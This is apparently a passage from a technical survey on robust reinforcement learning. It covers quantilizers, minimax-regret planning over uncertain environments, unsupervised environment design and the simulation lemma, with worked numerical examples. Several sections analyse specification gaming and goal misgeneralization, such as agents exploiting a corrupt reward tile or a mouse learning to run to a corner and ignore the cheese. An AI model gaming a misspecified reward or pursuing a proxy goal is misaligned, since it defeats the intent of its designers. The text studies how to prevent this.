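A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the mean cost under the trusted distribution D. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody has to know which actions are costly. If one in 10,000 actions drawn from D has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the mean cost under D is 0.01, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.1. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action could incur the full 100 every time.

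When D replaces the data distribution, the coverage ratio C(π̂) is at most 1/q. A quantilizer keeps this ratio small by construction, whereas ordinary training does not control it.

A smaller q raises the average learned reward but allows a larger average hidden cost. Suppose the learned reward of an action drawn from D is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true reward is the learned reward minus a hidden cost that averages 0.01 under D. The best fraction q of actions by learned reward has a mean learned reward of 1 − q/2 and a mean hidden cost of at most 0.01/q, so its mean true reward is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q.

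| Fraction q | Mean learned reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.2 | 0.775 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |

The guarantee is best near q = 0.14. It also implies that regret at q = 0.14 is at most 0.14, because the hidden cost is never negative and so no action has a true reward above 1.

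### When quantilizing is the best choice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's result that, with a well-chosen q, a quantilizer has the highest guaranteed true reward of any strategy. Let t be the largest ratio of an action's probability under a strategy S to its probability under D. An adversary limited to a mean cost of k under D does the most harm by putting all of it on the action with that ratio. The cost of that action is then k divided by its probability under D, so the expected cost of S is k · t. All strategies with the same t therefore have the same worst-case cost. Among them, the one with the highest learned reward gives the top actions t times their probability under D and the rest zero, which makes it the quantilizer with q = 1/t. This is a maximin result, and some other strategy may have a smaller worst-case regret.

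A strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action that has probability zero under D, because harm from that action does not count towards the mean. Carey points out that this affects methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. These methods tend to choose a single action, which has probability zero under D if there is a continuum of actions.

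The result assumes that the learned reward never undervalues an action. If it can be too low by up to b, the guaranteed true reward falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. With b = 0.1 in the example above, the guarantee at q = 0.14 drops from 0.86 to 0.24, and the best fraction rises to about 0.47, with a guarantee of 0.63. The drop is this large because an adversary can add 0.1 to the true reward of ordinary actions and subtract a much larger amount among the top-scoring ones, without changing the mean under D. Carey shows that if these hidden benefits have no limit, only exact imitation retains a guarantee. If instead the hidden losses have a limit and the benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation.

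The trusted distribution D must also have a small mean cost, and someone must have grounds for believing that it does. Records may not provide those grounds, since a disaster that D causes once in a million actions may never appear in them. The cost of an action must not depend on who takes it or how often. This condition can fail in a market, where one trader's unusual order may be harmless but thousands of copies of it cause a crash. Finally, the system must sample from D itself. A model trained to imitate people only approximates D, and if it makes a dangerous action a hundred times too likely, the bound on the cost of that action also rises a hundredfold.

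Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent's reward differed from its true score. In Mountain Car, the agent was rewarded for moving right, but its true score depended on finishing quickly. In Hopper, it was rewarded for leaning forward, but its true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. In Video Pinball, its reward was the game score, but Carey deducted points from its true score for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The demonstrations were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human runs, respectively.

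Quantilizers had higher true performance than the reward-maximising agents in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Video Pinball met the guarantee's conditions. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best recorded runs, and the best 1% of 3,835 runs is only 38. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for avoiding full optimisation than for choosing quantilizers over imitation.

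Everitt and colleagues obtained a bound without human demonstrations by assuming that few states have a wrong reward and many have a high one. Suppose that at most k of n states have a wrong observed reward, that for any threshold h at most a share h of the states have a true reward below h, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least h. There are at least (1 − h)n of these, and at most k are worthless, so the agent's true reward per step is at least h · [1 − k/((1 − h)n)]. The best threshold is 1 − √(k/n), which gives a regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(k/n))². If 0.1% of the states have a wrong reward, the bound is about 0.06.

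They tested the method on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. All other tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of about 0.92 but a true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. The quantilizing agents reached a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal tiles, and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one, depending on the threshold. All the thresholds (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) admit the same tiles, and choosing equally between the single goal tile and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, so the shortfall probably comes from how the agents learned, not from the quantilizing rule.

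### Quantilizing over many steps

Applying a quantilizer separately at every step of an episode quickly weakens the guarantee. With q = 0.5, each step can double the probability of a dangerous choice, so a dangerous sequence of ten steps may be 1,024 times as likely as under D. To keep the guarantee, the policy as a whole has to stay close to trusted behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues found that sampling from the policies with the highest observed return can fail, because many of those policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general method chooses policies that collect their reward from separate groups of states, and picks each with a probability proportional to the size of its group. They describe it as a theoretical construction that needs too much data and computation for practical use.

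A more workable version limits the occupancy measure. If a trusted reference policy has an expected hidden cost of at most η per step, and the new policy visits no state more than t times as often as the reference policy does, then the new policy's expected hidden cost is at most η · t per step. The one-line proof for quantilizers also works here. For example, if the largest proportional increase is in a state where the reference policy spends 1% of its time and the new policy spends 5%, then t is 5. With η at 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 0.05 per step.

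In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) finds the policy that maximises learned return minus this worst-case cost, for discounted rewards and hidden costs that depend on the state. The method is a linear programme over occupancy measures. It maximises a number V that, for every state, is at most the learned return minus η times the new policy's visits divided by the reference policy's visits. The programme is solvable exactly in polynomial time, unlike the minimax-regret problem over a general set. A hidden cost could be arbitrarily large in states that the reference policy never visits, so a separate constraint sets their occupancy to zero, however high their learned reward.

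## Bounding regret over a set of possible environments

Against an environment adversary, the analyst assumes the reward function r is correct and keeps it fixed. The uncertainty set U now contains the environments that might be the real one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a common way to choose U, which is to estimate the transition probabilities from past data and include every environment whose probabilities are within some distance of the estimate. The analyst then proceeds as with uncertain rewards.

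Errors in the transition probabilities can cost far more than reward errors of the same size. Let P̂ be the estimated environment and π̂ the policy that is optimal for it. Suppose that for every state-action pair, the probability of landing in any given group of states differs by at most ε between P̂ and the real environment P. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error at step t changes the expected reward over the remaining H − t steps by at most ε(H − t). Adding up over the episode gives at most εH(H − 1)/2 for the return of any one policy. Regret compares two policies, so

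Reg(π̂; r, P) ≤ H(H − 1)ε.

With a transition error of ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is 19, which is almost useless because regret cannot exceed 20. A reward error of 0.05 gave a bound of 2. The transition bound is larger because a wrong transition can leave the agent in the wrong place for the rest of the episode, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

### The delivery problem with an uncertain route

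Suppose a delivery is worth exactly 1, but the direct route's chance of success, p, could be anything from 0.18 to 0.9. The detour still succeeds with probability 0.8, and staying put still gives a reward of 0.6. The best achievable return is the larger of p and 0.8, so regret is again convex in p, and the analyst only has to check p = 0.18 and p = 0.9.

| Policy | Regret if p = 0.18 | Regret if p = 0.9 | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
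|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.62 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Direct 0.139, detour 0.861 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.714 | 0.086 |

Staying is never worthwhile, since the detour returns 0.2 more whatever p is. If the agent takes the direct route with probability x and the detour otherwise, its regret is 0.62x at p = 0.18 and 0.1(1 − x) at p = 0.9. Both are about 0.086 when x = 0.1/0.72 ≈ 0.139.

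No policy can have a lower worst-case regret. Suppose the adversary draws p = 0.9 with probability 0.861 and p = 0.18 otherwise, so that p averages 0.8. Both routes then have an expected return of 0.8, and no policy can have a higher one. Someone who knew p would have an expected return of 0.861 × 0.9 + 0.139 × 0.8 ≈ 0.886, so every policy has an average regret of at least 0.086.

All this assumes the agent must choose without knowing p. If it can observe p first, say from a traffic report, it takes the direct route when p is above 0.8 and the detour otherwise, and has zero regret. Much of what follows depends on whether the agent can tell which environment it is in.

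### Why larger problems are hard

The delivery problem is easy because the agent goes through the uncertain transition at most once. If a path has several uncertain transitions, its probability depends on the product of their probabilities, so expected return is no longer linear in them. The worst environment may then lie in the middle of the set.

Checking only the extreme environments in a set can miss regret, as an example from Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows. An attempt fails with probability x, and a success on the first attempt is worth 1 after discounting. One policy gives up after a failure and returns 1 − x. The other goes back and tries again after each failure, which takes two steps at a discount factor of 1/2, so it returns (1 − x)/(1 − x/4). The policy that gives up therefore has regret x(1 − x)/(4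 − x). This is zero when attempts never fail or always fail, but it reaches about 0.072 near x = 0.54.

Computing the maximin value is much easier if the adversary can set the transitions of each state-action pair independently. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode, still applies in that case. At each pair, the adversary picks the transition that leads to the worst future, and that choice remains optimal whatever it chooses elsewhere. This does not work for regret, because a transition that hurts the agent may hurt the best competing policy even more. Engelen and colleagues proved that, with independent uncertainty, even checking whether a given policy has worst-case regret below a threshold is coNP-hard. Comparing two policies becomes easy if they share no uncertain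 transition.

An earlier result appears to contradict this. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) split a policy's regret into contributions from each step. An action's contribution is the best value available from the current state minus the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. They then let the adversary choose the environment again at every step, after seeing the agent's action, and solved the resulting game by dynamic programming. They claimed that this method efficiently computes the exact minimax regret when uncertainties are independent.

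The delivery problem is a counterexample. An adversary who reacts to the action sets p = 0.18 if the agent goes direct, for a regret of 0.62, and p = 0.9 if it takes the detour, for a regret of 0.1. The game's solution is therefore always to take the detour, but its regret of 0.1 is higher than the true minimax regret of 0.086. The detour's regret depends on p even though p is a parameter of the direct route, so independent transitions do not make the contributions to regret independent. The method still gives a valid upper bound, because an adversary who can switch environments can also keep the same one.

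### Planning over a list of environments

Many uncertain parts of an environment depend on one another. Rigter and colleagues planned routes for an underwater glider whose mission might take place at any hour between 6 am and 6 pm, and the hour determines the currents everywhere. They represented this uncertainty with 12 complete environments, one for each hourly forecast. A planner that let the adversary switch forecasts at every step would guard against combinations of currents that cannot occur.

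Their remedy was to let the adversary switch environments only every n steps. The result is still an upper bound, and multiplying n by a whole number never loosens it, but the computation grows quickly with n. In tests on the glider, disaster rescue and medical treatment problems, larger n reduced worst-case regret substantially. Policies planned on 15 sampled environments in the rescue and medical problems also did well on 100 fresh samples, which is evidence about typical samples but doesn't bound the regret in unsampled environments.

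*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* studies exact solutions for a finite set of environments. Minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard even for a single deterministic policy. The proof encodes Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding one true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause becomes an environment, each action sets a variable, and a policy with zero regret in every environment exists only if the formula can be satisfied.

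The KAPS algorithm searches a tree of partly specified policies. For each branch, it completes the policy separately for each environment, in whatever way is best for that environment. A single shared policy can do no better than that, so the largest remaining regret is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every policy in the branch. KAPS discards the branch if this bound is no lower than the worst-case regret of the best policy found so far. Given unlimited time, it returns the optimal policy, and if it stops early, it reports how far from optimal its answer could be.

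On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 and came within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine of the problems, while an older exact method did so on three. On a rescue problem with 12 environments, its worst-case regret was 0.34, versus 0.57 for a version of Rigter and colleagues' method with n = 3. KAPS is limited to deterministic policies, so in the delivery problem it would return the detour.

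Its main purpose is to prepare several policies. A rescue team, for example, may learn the layout of a disaster area too late to train for a new plan but in time to choose between plans it has practised. KAPS divides the environments into k groups and finds one policy for each. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every benchmark and eliminated it on two. The delivery problem also needs only two policies, the direct route and the detour, once the agent knows p.

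Engelen and colleagues give a similar example of a device with an unknown amount of slip. A single setting has a worst-case regret of 1/4, while three prepared settings reduce it to 1/16 and five to 1/64. These figures assume someone picks the best prepared setting for the actual slip. If the device has to find it by trial and error, the losses during that search add to the regret.

### Unsupervised environment design

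In a simulator, the set of environments is usually too large to list. A 13-by-13 maze in which each cell is either wall or floor has 2¹⁶⁹ layouts, or about 10⁵¹. Unsupervised environment design (UED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced, searches such a set while the agent trains. Researchers call each environment a level.

A generator proposes levels, the agent attempts them with its current policy, and the system estimates the agent's regret on each. The agent then trains on the levels with the highest estimates, using ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its return. As its regret on those levels falls, other levels become the ones with the highest regret, and the generator starts proposing those instead. The generator can itself be a network trained with a reward that increases with the agent's regret. Alternatively, the system can draw levels at random and keep those with high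 regret in a buffer for later training, perhaps making small edits to produce variants.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that if the process reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent has a minimax-regret policy. That result does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. The usual alternative, domain randomisation, draws training levels from a fixed distribution regardless of the agent's regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case in which every level has the same value to the generator.

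### How training estimates regret

Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable return on each level, which is normally unknown. Dennis and colleagues substitute a second agent's score, which underestimates regret whenever that agent also plays badly.

Two estimates that need less computation are more common. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus the return predicted by its value function, a network that estimates future return from the current position. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than its value function predicted, counting shortfalls as zero.

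Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss, tend to miss the hardest levels. If the agent has never done well on a level, its highest return there is low, and so is the MaxMC score. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than predicted, but on a difficult level it is more likely to do worse.

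Mead and colleagues base their own estimate of regret on opportunities that the agent wasted. Suppose the agent's expected return at the start of a level is 0.3. Halfway through, it reaches a position near the goal where its expected return is 0.9, then wanders off. If the level has no randomness, some policy can repeat those first steps and collect 0.9, so the agent's regret is at least 0.6, ignoring discounting. This inference fails if the value function is too optimistic, and impossible levels can then get high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, which excludes very hard levels along with impossible ones.

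Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the two common estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss, track true regret. They used a simulated robot that navigates by laser readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. When the robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal, true regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly. Positive value loss was so noisy that it gave priority to levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

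They proposed ranking levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate on the level. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always or never succeeds. They then drew 10,000 random solvable levels and evaluated each trained agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained by learnability did better on these levels than agents trained with the regret estimates.

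An agent trained on true regret, with impossible levels removed, did about as well as one trained on learnability. The fault therefore lies in the regret estimates rather than in the theory of minimax regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* has since adopted learnability. Learnability is an awkward replacement for regret for anyone who needs a worst-case bound, because a solvable level that the agent always fails has the largest possible regret but zero learnability.

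### When the search stalls

Problems would remain even if regret were measured accurately. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a set with two kinds of level. The first is a T-shaped maze with the goal at the left or right end, where the agent cannot tell which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong end gives −1. The agent can do no better than choose at random, which returns 0 on average, while a policy that went to the correct end would return 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and no training can reduce it. The second kind is an ordinary maze, in which the agent can see what it needs and reaching the goal gives 0.9.

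Regret on an ordinary maze never exceeds 0.9, whereas every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1 on the T-mazes. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up producing only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right, and the agent learns nothing more. The agent's worst-case regret is then 1, the lowest possible, so its policy is minimax-regret even though it may be hopeless at ordinary mazes. The bound is correct but does not guarantee good performance on those mazes.

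The proposed remedy solves the problem in rounds. After the first round, the agent's behaviour stays fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the generator has used. The generator must then choose from the remaining levels, and the agent minimises its worst-case regret on those without changing the fixed behaviour. Each round preserves the original guarantee and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Continuing until every level has been used is infeasible in a large simulator, so in practice the procedure has to stop early.

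### Proxy goals in rare situations

Minimax regret is also relevant to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a proxy goal that matches the true goal in nearly all its training levels but differs from it after deployment. In an example from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), a mouse has to find cheese that is almost always in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

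They classify levels by whether training there could correct the mistake. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. An example is the maze with cheese in the corner, where the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The policy can observe which level it is in.

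Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises expected return over the training distribution. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the theorem assumes only that it finds a policy within ε of the optimum, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal throughout deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than C in each distinguishing level by doing so. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore within ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss there exceeds βC.

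By Theorem 2, if training minimises worst-case regret over all distributions of levels to within ε of the minimum, the resulting policy's expected return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. Because the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. The proof does not depend on the proxy goal, so nobody has to know in advance what the agent might wrongly learn.

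Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), training gets within 0.02 of its objective (ε = 0.02), every deployment level is distinguishing (β = 1) and C = 0.5. The mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so ordinary training may produce this policy. In deployment it loses more than 0.5, while a policy within 0.02 of the minimax regret loses at most 0.02.

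| | Ordinary training | Minimax-regret training |
|---|---|---|
| What must be within 0.02 of optimal | average return in training | worst-case regret over all levels |
| Loss in deployment | may exceed 0.5 | at most 0.02 |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of minimax regret. Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy is possible, but training may not find it. Training to within 0.005 of the optimum would also exclude it, because a policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.005 on average in training. An ε of 0.02 is a much stricter requirement in Theorem 2, because training must get that close to the optimum in the worst level that exists. If the generator finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. With η = 0.1, the loss in deployment could be as high as 0.12.

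The guarantee weakens further if the agent cannot fully observe its level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then add to ε the difference between the minimax regret and the regret that no policy can avoid in deployment. In the set with T-mazes, the minimax regret is 1. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, the unavoidable regret is 0, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1 + ε in mazes where no policy can lose more than 0.9.

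### Grid-world experiments

Theorem 2 assumes that training gets close to the minimax regret, and whether current methods do so has to be tested by experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is valuable. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to hoard keys wastes time collecting more than it can use.

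They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with two UED methods, both of which keep a buffer of 4,096 high-regret levels. The simpler method can only replay levels it has already drawn from the training distribution. The other, ACCEL, also edits levels, for example by moving a wall, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each UED method used one of two regret estimates. The first is the best return so far on the level minus the current average return. The second replaces the best return so far with the true optimal return, which an exact algorithm computes for each maze.

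Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner and key environments until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that learned the wrong goal did well on ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish efficiently on distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn.

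With UED, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough for every variant to generalise well in the corner environment. ACCEL with the exact optimum generalised well in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The buffers held a far higher share of distinguishing levels than random sampling would produce, as Theorem 2 would suggest. In the dish environment, even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomisation did worse at the lowest shares than most UED methods did after 200 million.

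Every method except ACCEL with the exact optimum learned the wrong goal when the share fell below some threshold. In the key environment, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than domain randomisation. With only three chests on the grid, the agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so its best return so far is a poor estimate of the optimum. Levels with many chests then seem to have more regret, and ACCEL's edits produce more of them. ACCEL with the exact optimum came closest to the theory, but it relied on an exact solver, which would not exist for a realistic task.

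The main methods were also limited by sampling, because they could amplify distinguishing levels only if the training distribution contained some. Another version of ACCEL generalised correctly even when the distribution contained none. Its edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. The generator must therefore have some way to produce the rare levels.

The dish environment was also built to provoke the failure, since the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When each was encoded once, all methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust. This doesn't undermine the comparison between methods, but the 1% threshold is weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere.

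Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a generator that minimises the agent's return, following the maximin rule. In the corner environment, it filled around 80% of its buffer with mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Agents trained on these levels did badly everywhere, even in ordinary mazes.

### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

All these results depend on the training reward reliably favouring the true goal in distinguishing levels, a condition Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. Their experiments satisfy it by construction, since the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these corner cases. A reward fitted to human judgements may well be wrong there, because situations that are rare in training are usually rare in the human comparisons too.

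Suppose the labellers only saw cheese in the corner, and the learned reward is given for reaching the corner. In 99% of training levels the cheese is in the corner, so this makes no difference. In the other 1%, a mouse that goes to the cheese is doing the right thing but has high regret under the learned reward. The generator therefore proposes more of these levels, and training teaches the mouse to run to the corner.

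When the learned reward is wrong, the earlier numbers can favor ordinary training over minimax-regret training. A policy that always goes to the cheese loses at most 0.01 of the learned return on average, so ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.02 may leave it unchanged. Minimax-regret training with the same tolerance allows a loss of at most 0.02 in each level. If ignoring the corner reduces the learned return by more than that, the correct policy no longer meets the tolerance. Theorem 2 still holds, but it guarantees near-optimal learned return even in the levels where the learned reward is wrong.

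The direction of the error also matters, because the search favours levels where the learned reward is too high over levels where it is too low. Suppose the best return in a normal level is 1, but in some strange level the learned reward gives 5 for a useless trick. An agent that doesn't use the trick has an estimated regret of up to 5 there, so the level goes to the top of the ranking. (If the estimate is based on the best return so far, this happens only after the agent has stumbled on the trick.) If the learned reward instead gives nothing for a real success, every policy scores zero, so the estimated regret is zero and the level drops out of training.

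A developer could use the first tendency by asking people to judge the agent's behaviour in the levels that the generator proposes most often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. The uncertainty set would then have to contain reward functions as well as environments.

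## When a bound for one adversary also covers the other

To reuse a bound against one kind of error for the other, an analyst can rewrite a transition error as a reward error, or a reward error as a transition error, but each rewriting loses something.

### Turning a transition error into a reward error

Let P be the environment in the model and P′ the real one, with the same starting states. Fix a policy π, and let V′(s) be the expected return that π collects in P′ from state s to the end of the episode. (The state includes the number of steps left.) This value function satisfies

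V′(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + Σ P′(s′ | s, a) · V′(s′)],

where the outer sum is over actions and the inner sum over next states. Now write P′ as P + (P′ − P) and define

e(s, a) = Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] · V′(s′), summed over next states s′.

The equation becomes

V′(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + e(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V′(s′)].

This is the equation for the policy's value in the modelled environment P when the reward is r + e. Therefore

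J(π; r, P′) − J(π; r, P) = Σ d(s, a) · e(s, a),

where d is the policy's occupancy measure in P. For one fixed policy, a transition error has exactly the same effect as adding e to the reward. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives the discounted version. If the rewards are wrong as well, their error simply joins the sum, as in the version of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). Researchers call this family of results the simulation lemma.

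In the delivery problem, suppose the direct route's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.18. A delivery is worth 1 and a failure 0, so e = (0.18 − 0.9) × 1 = −0.72 for taking the direct route and 0 for everything else.

The size of e depends on how much the next states differ in value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds each one-step error by half the range of the value function times the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. Moving 5% of the probability from one next state to another changes the expected value by at most 0.01 if the possible next states are worth between 5 and 5.2, but by up to 0.5 if they are worth between 0 and 10.

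Because e contains V′, it depends on the policy. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.9 in the model but 0.5 in reality, and behind it is a reward of 10 on the left and nothing on the right. When a policy tries the door, e is (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 = −4 if the policy then turns left and 0 if it turns right. No single change to the reward for trying the door is correct for both policies.

This matters because regret compares two policies. The bound of 2Hε for reward errors treats the trained policy and the best policy separately, so it still holds if each has its own e, with ε the largest absolute value of either. A bound that requires the same reward function for both policies may fail. For example, a constant error cancels when both policies share it, but not when e is −0.5 everywhere for one policy and zero for the other.

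### Why transition errors grow faster

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses an example with two states. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in the first state and no reward in the second. In the model, the agent always stays in its current state. In reality, it moves from the first state to the second with a small probability at each step and never returns.

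Suppose the probability of a slip is 0.05 and the episode has 20 steps. The model predicts a return of 20, but the real expected return is 12.8. The equivalent reward error is −0.62 at the first step, more than 12 times the transition error, because a slip there loses all later reward. It is zero at the last step. If the reward had instead been 0.05 too high at every step, the return would have been only 1 lower than predicted.

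| Steps | Loss from a reward error of 0.05 | Loss from a transition error of 0.05 | Usual bound, εH(H − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 80.1 | 247.5 |

Going from five steps to ten doubles the loss from the reward error and roughly quadruples the loss from the transition error. This growth with H² can't continue indefinitely, since the agent can't lose more than the whole return. The usual bound can exceed this limit because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound equals the actual loss in this example, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. A policy trained in the wrong model has a regret of at most twice their bound. For 20 steps and an error of 0.05, using their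 bound lowers the regret bound from 19 to 14.3, which is still poor.

### Turning an unknown reward into a hidden state

The reverse rewriting, which turns a reward adversary into an environment adversary, is simpler. Each reward function in U gets a label θ, which becomes part of the state. The adversary picks θ at the start of the episode, and it never changes. The reward for taking action a in state (s, θ) is r_θ(s, a), where r_θ is the function labelled θ. This gives a single known reward function, and the only unknown is the starting state, which is part of the environment.

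The rewriting is faithful only if the policy cannot see θ. A delivery agent that could see a delivery's value would stay when it was worth 0.2 and take the direct route when it was worth 1, with no regret in either case. Without that information, its worst-case regret is at least 0.175. More training cannot lower this bound, because nothing the agent observes depends on θ.

The T-mazes in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* have the same structure, where the hidden label indicates which end holds the goal. An agent could be given a better view of the maze, whereas no sensor can detect what people would endorse on reflection.

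The hidden label also weakens the guarantees for environment adversaries. When the label is hidden, Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues limits regret only to the minimax regret plus ε, which is 0.175 + ε in the delivery problem. A level generator that searches for high regret may also get stuck on the cases where the evidence about the reward is most ambiguous, as it does on the T-mazes.

So an environment bound covers reward errors only if it was derived for a policy that cannot observe which environment it is in.

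### Robustness as a penalty

Some of the most popular training methods already protect against a reward adversary because they regularize the policy, meaning that they subtract a penalty from the return during training. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that maximising the worst-case return over a set of rewards is equivalent to maximising the ordinary return minus a penalty on the policy.

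The proof is easiest to see in a single state. Suppose the vector of true rewards for the actions lies within a distance α of the learned one. The policy's expected reward is the inner product of the true reward vector with the policy's action probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can lower it by at most α times the length of the probability vector, √(Σ π(a | s)²), and can achieve that maximum. With α = 0.1 and two actions, the adversary can lower the expected reward by 0.1 if the policy always picks the same action, but only by 0.071 if it picks each half the time. Randomizing helps because the adversary can change the reward vector only by a limited amount, and a change to one action's reward matters only when the policy picks that action.

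For transition errors, Derman and colleagues found a second penalty, which multiplies the same length by the size of the whole value function. In discounted problems it is

α_P · γ · ‖V‖ · √(Σ π(a | s)²),

where α_P is the allowed transition error and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of squared state values. With 25 states worth 10 each, ‖V‖ is 50. At a discount factor of 0.95, a transition error of 0.01 then costs 0.475 times the length of the probability vector, whereas a reward error of 0.01 costs 0.01 times that length. This is the same asymmetry as in the two-state example. (The figure is somewhat pessimistic, because their set also includes perturbed probabilities that don't add up to 1. With proper probabilities, a transition error is harmless when all states have the same value.)

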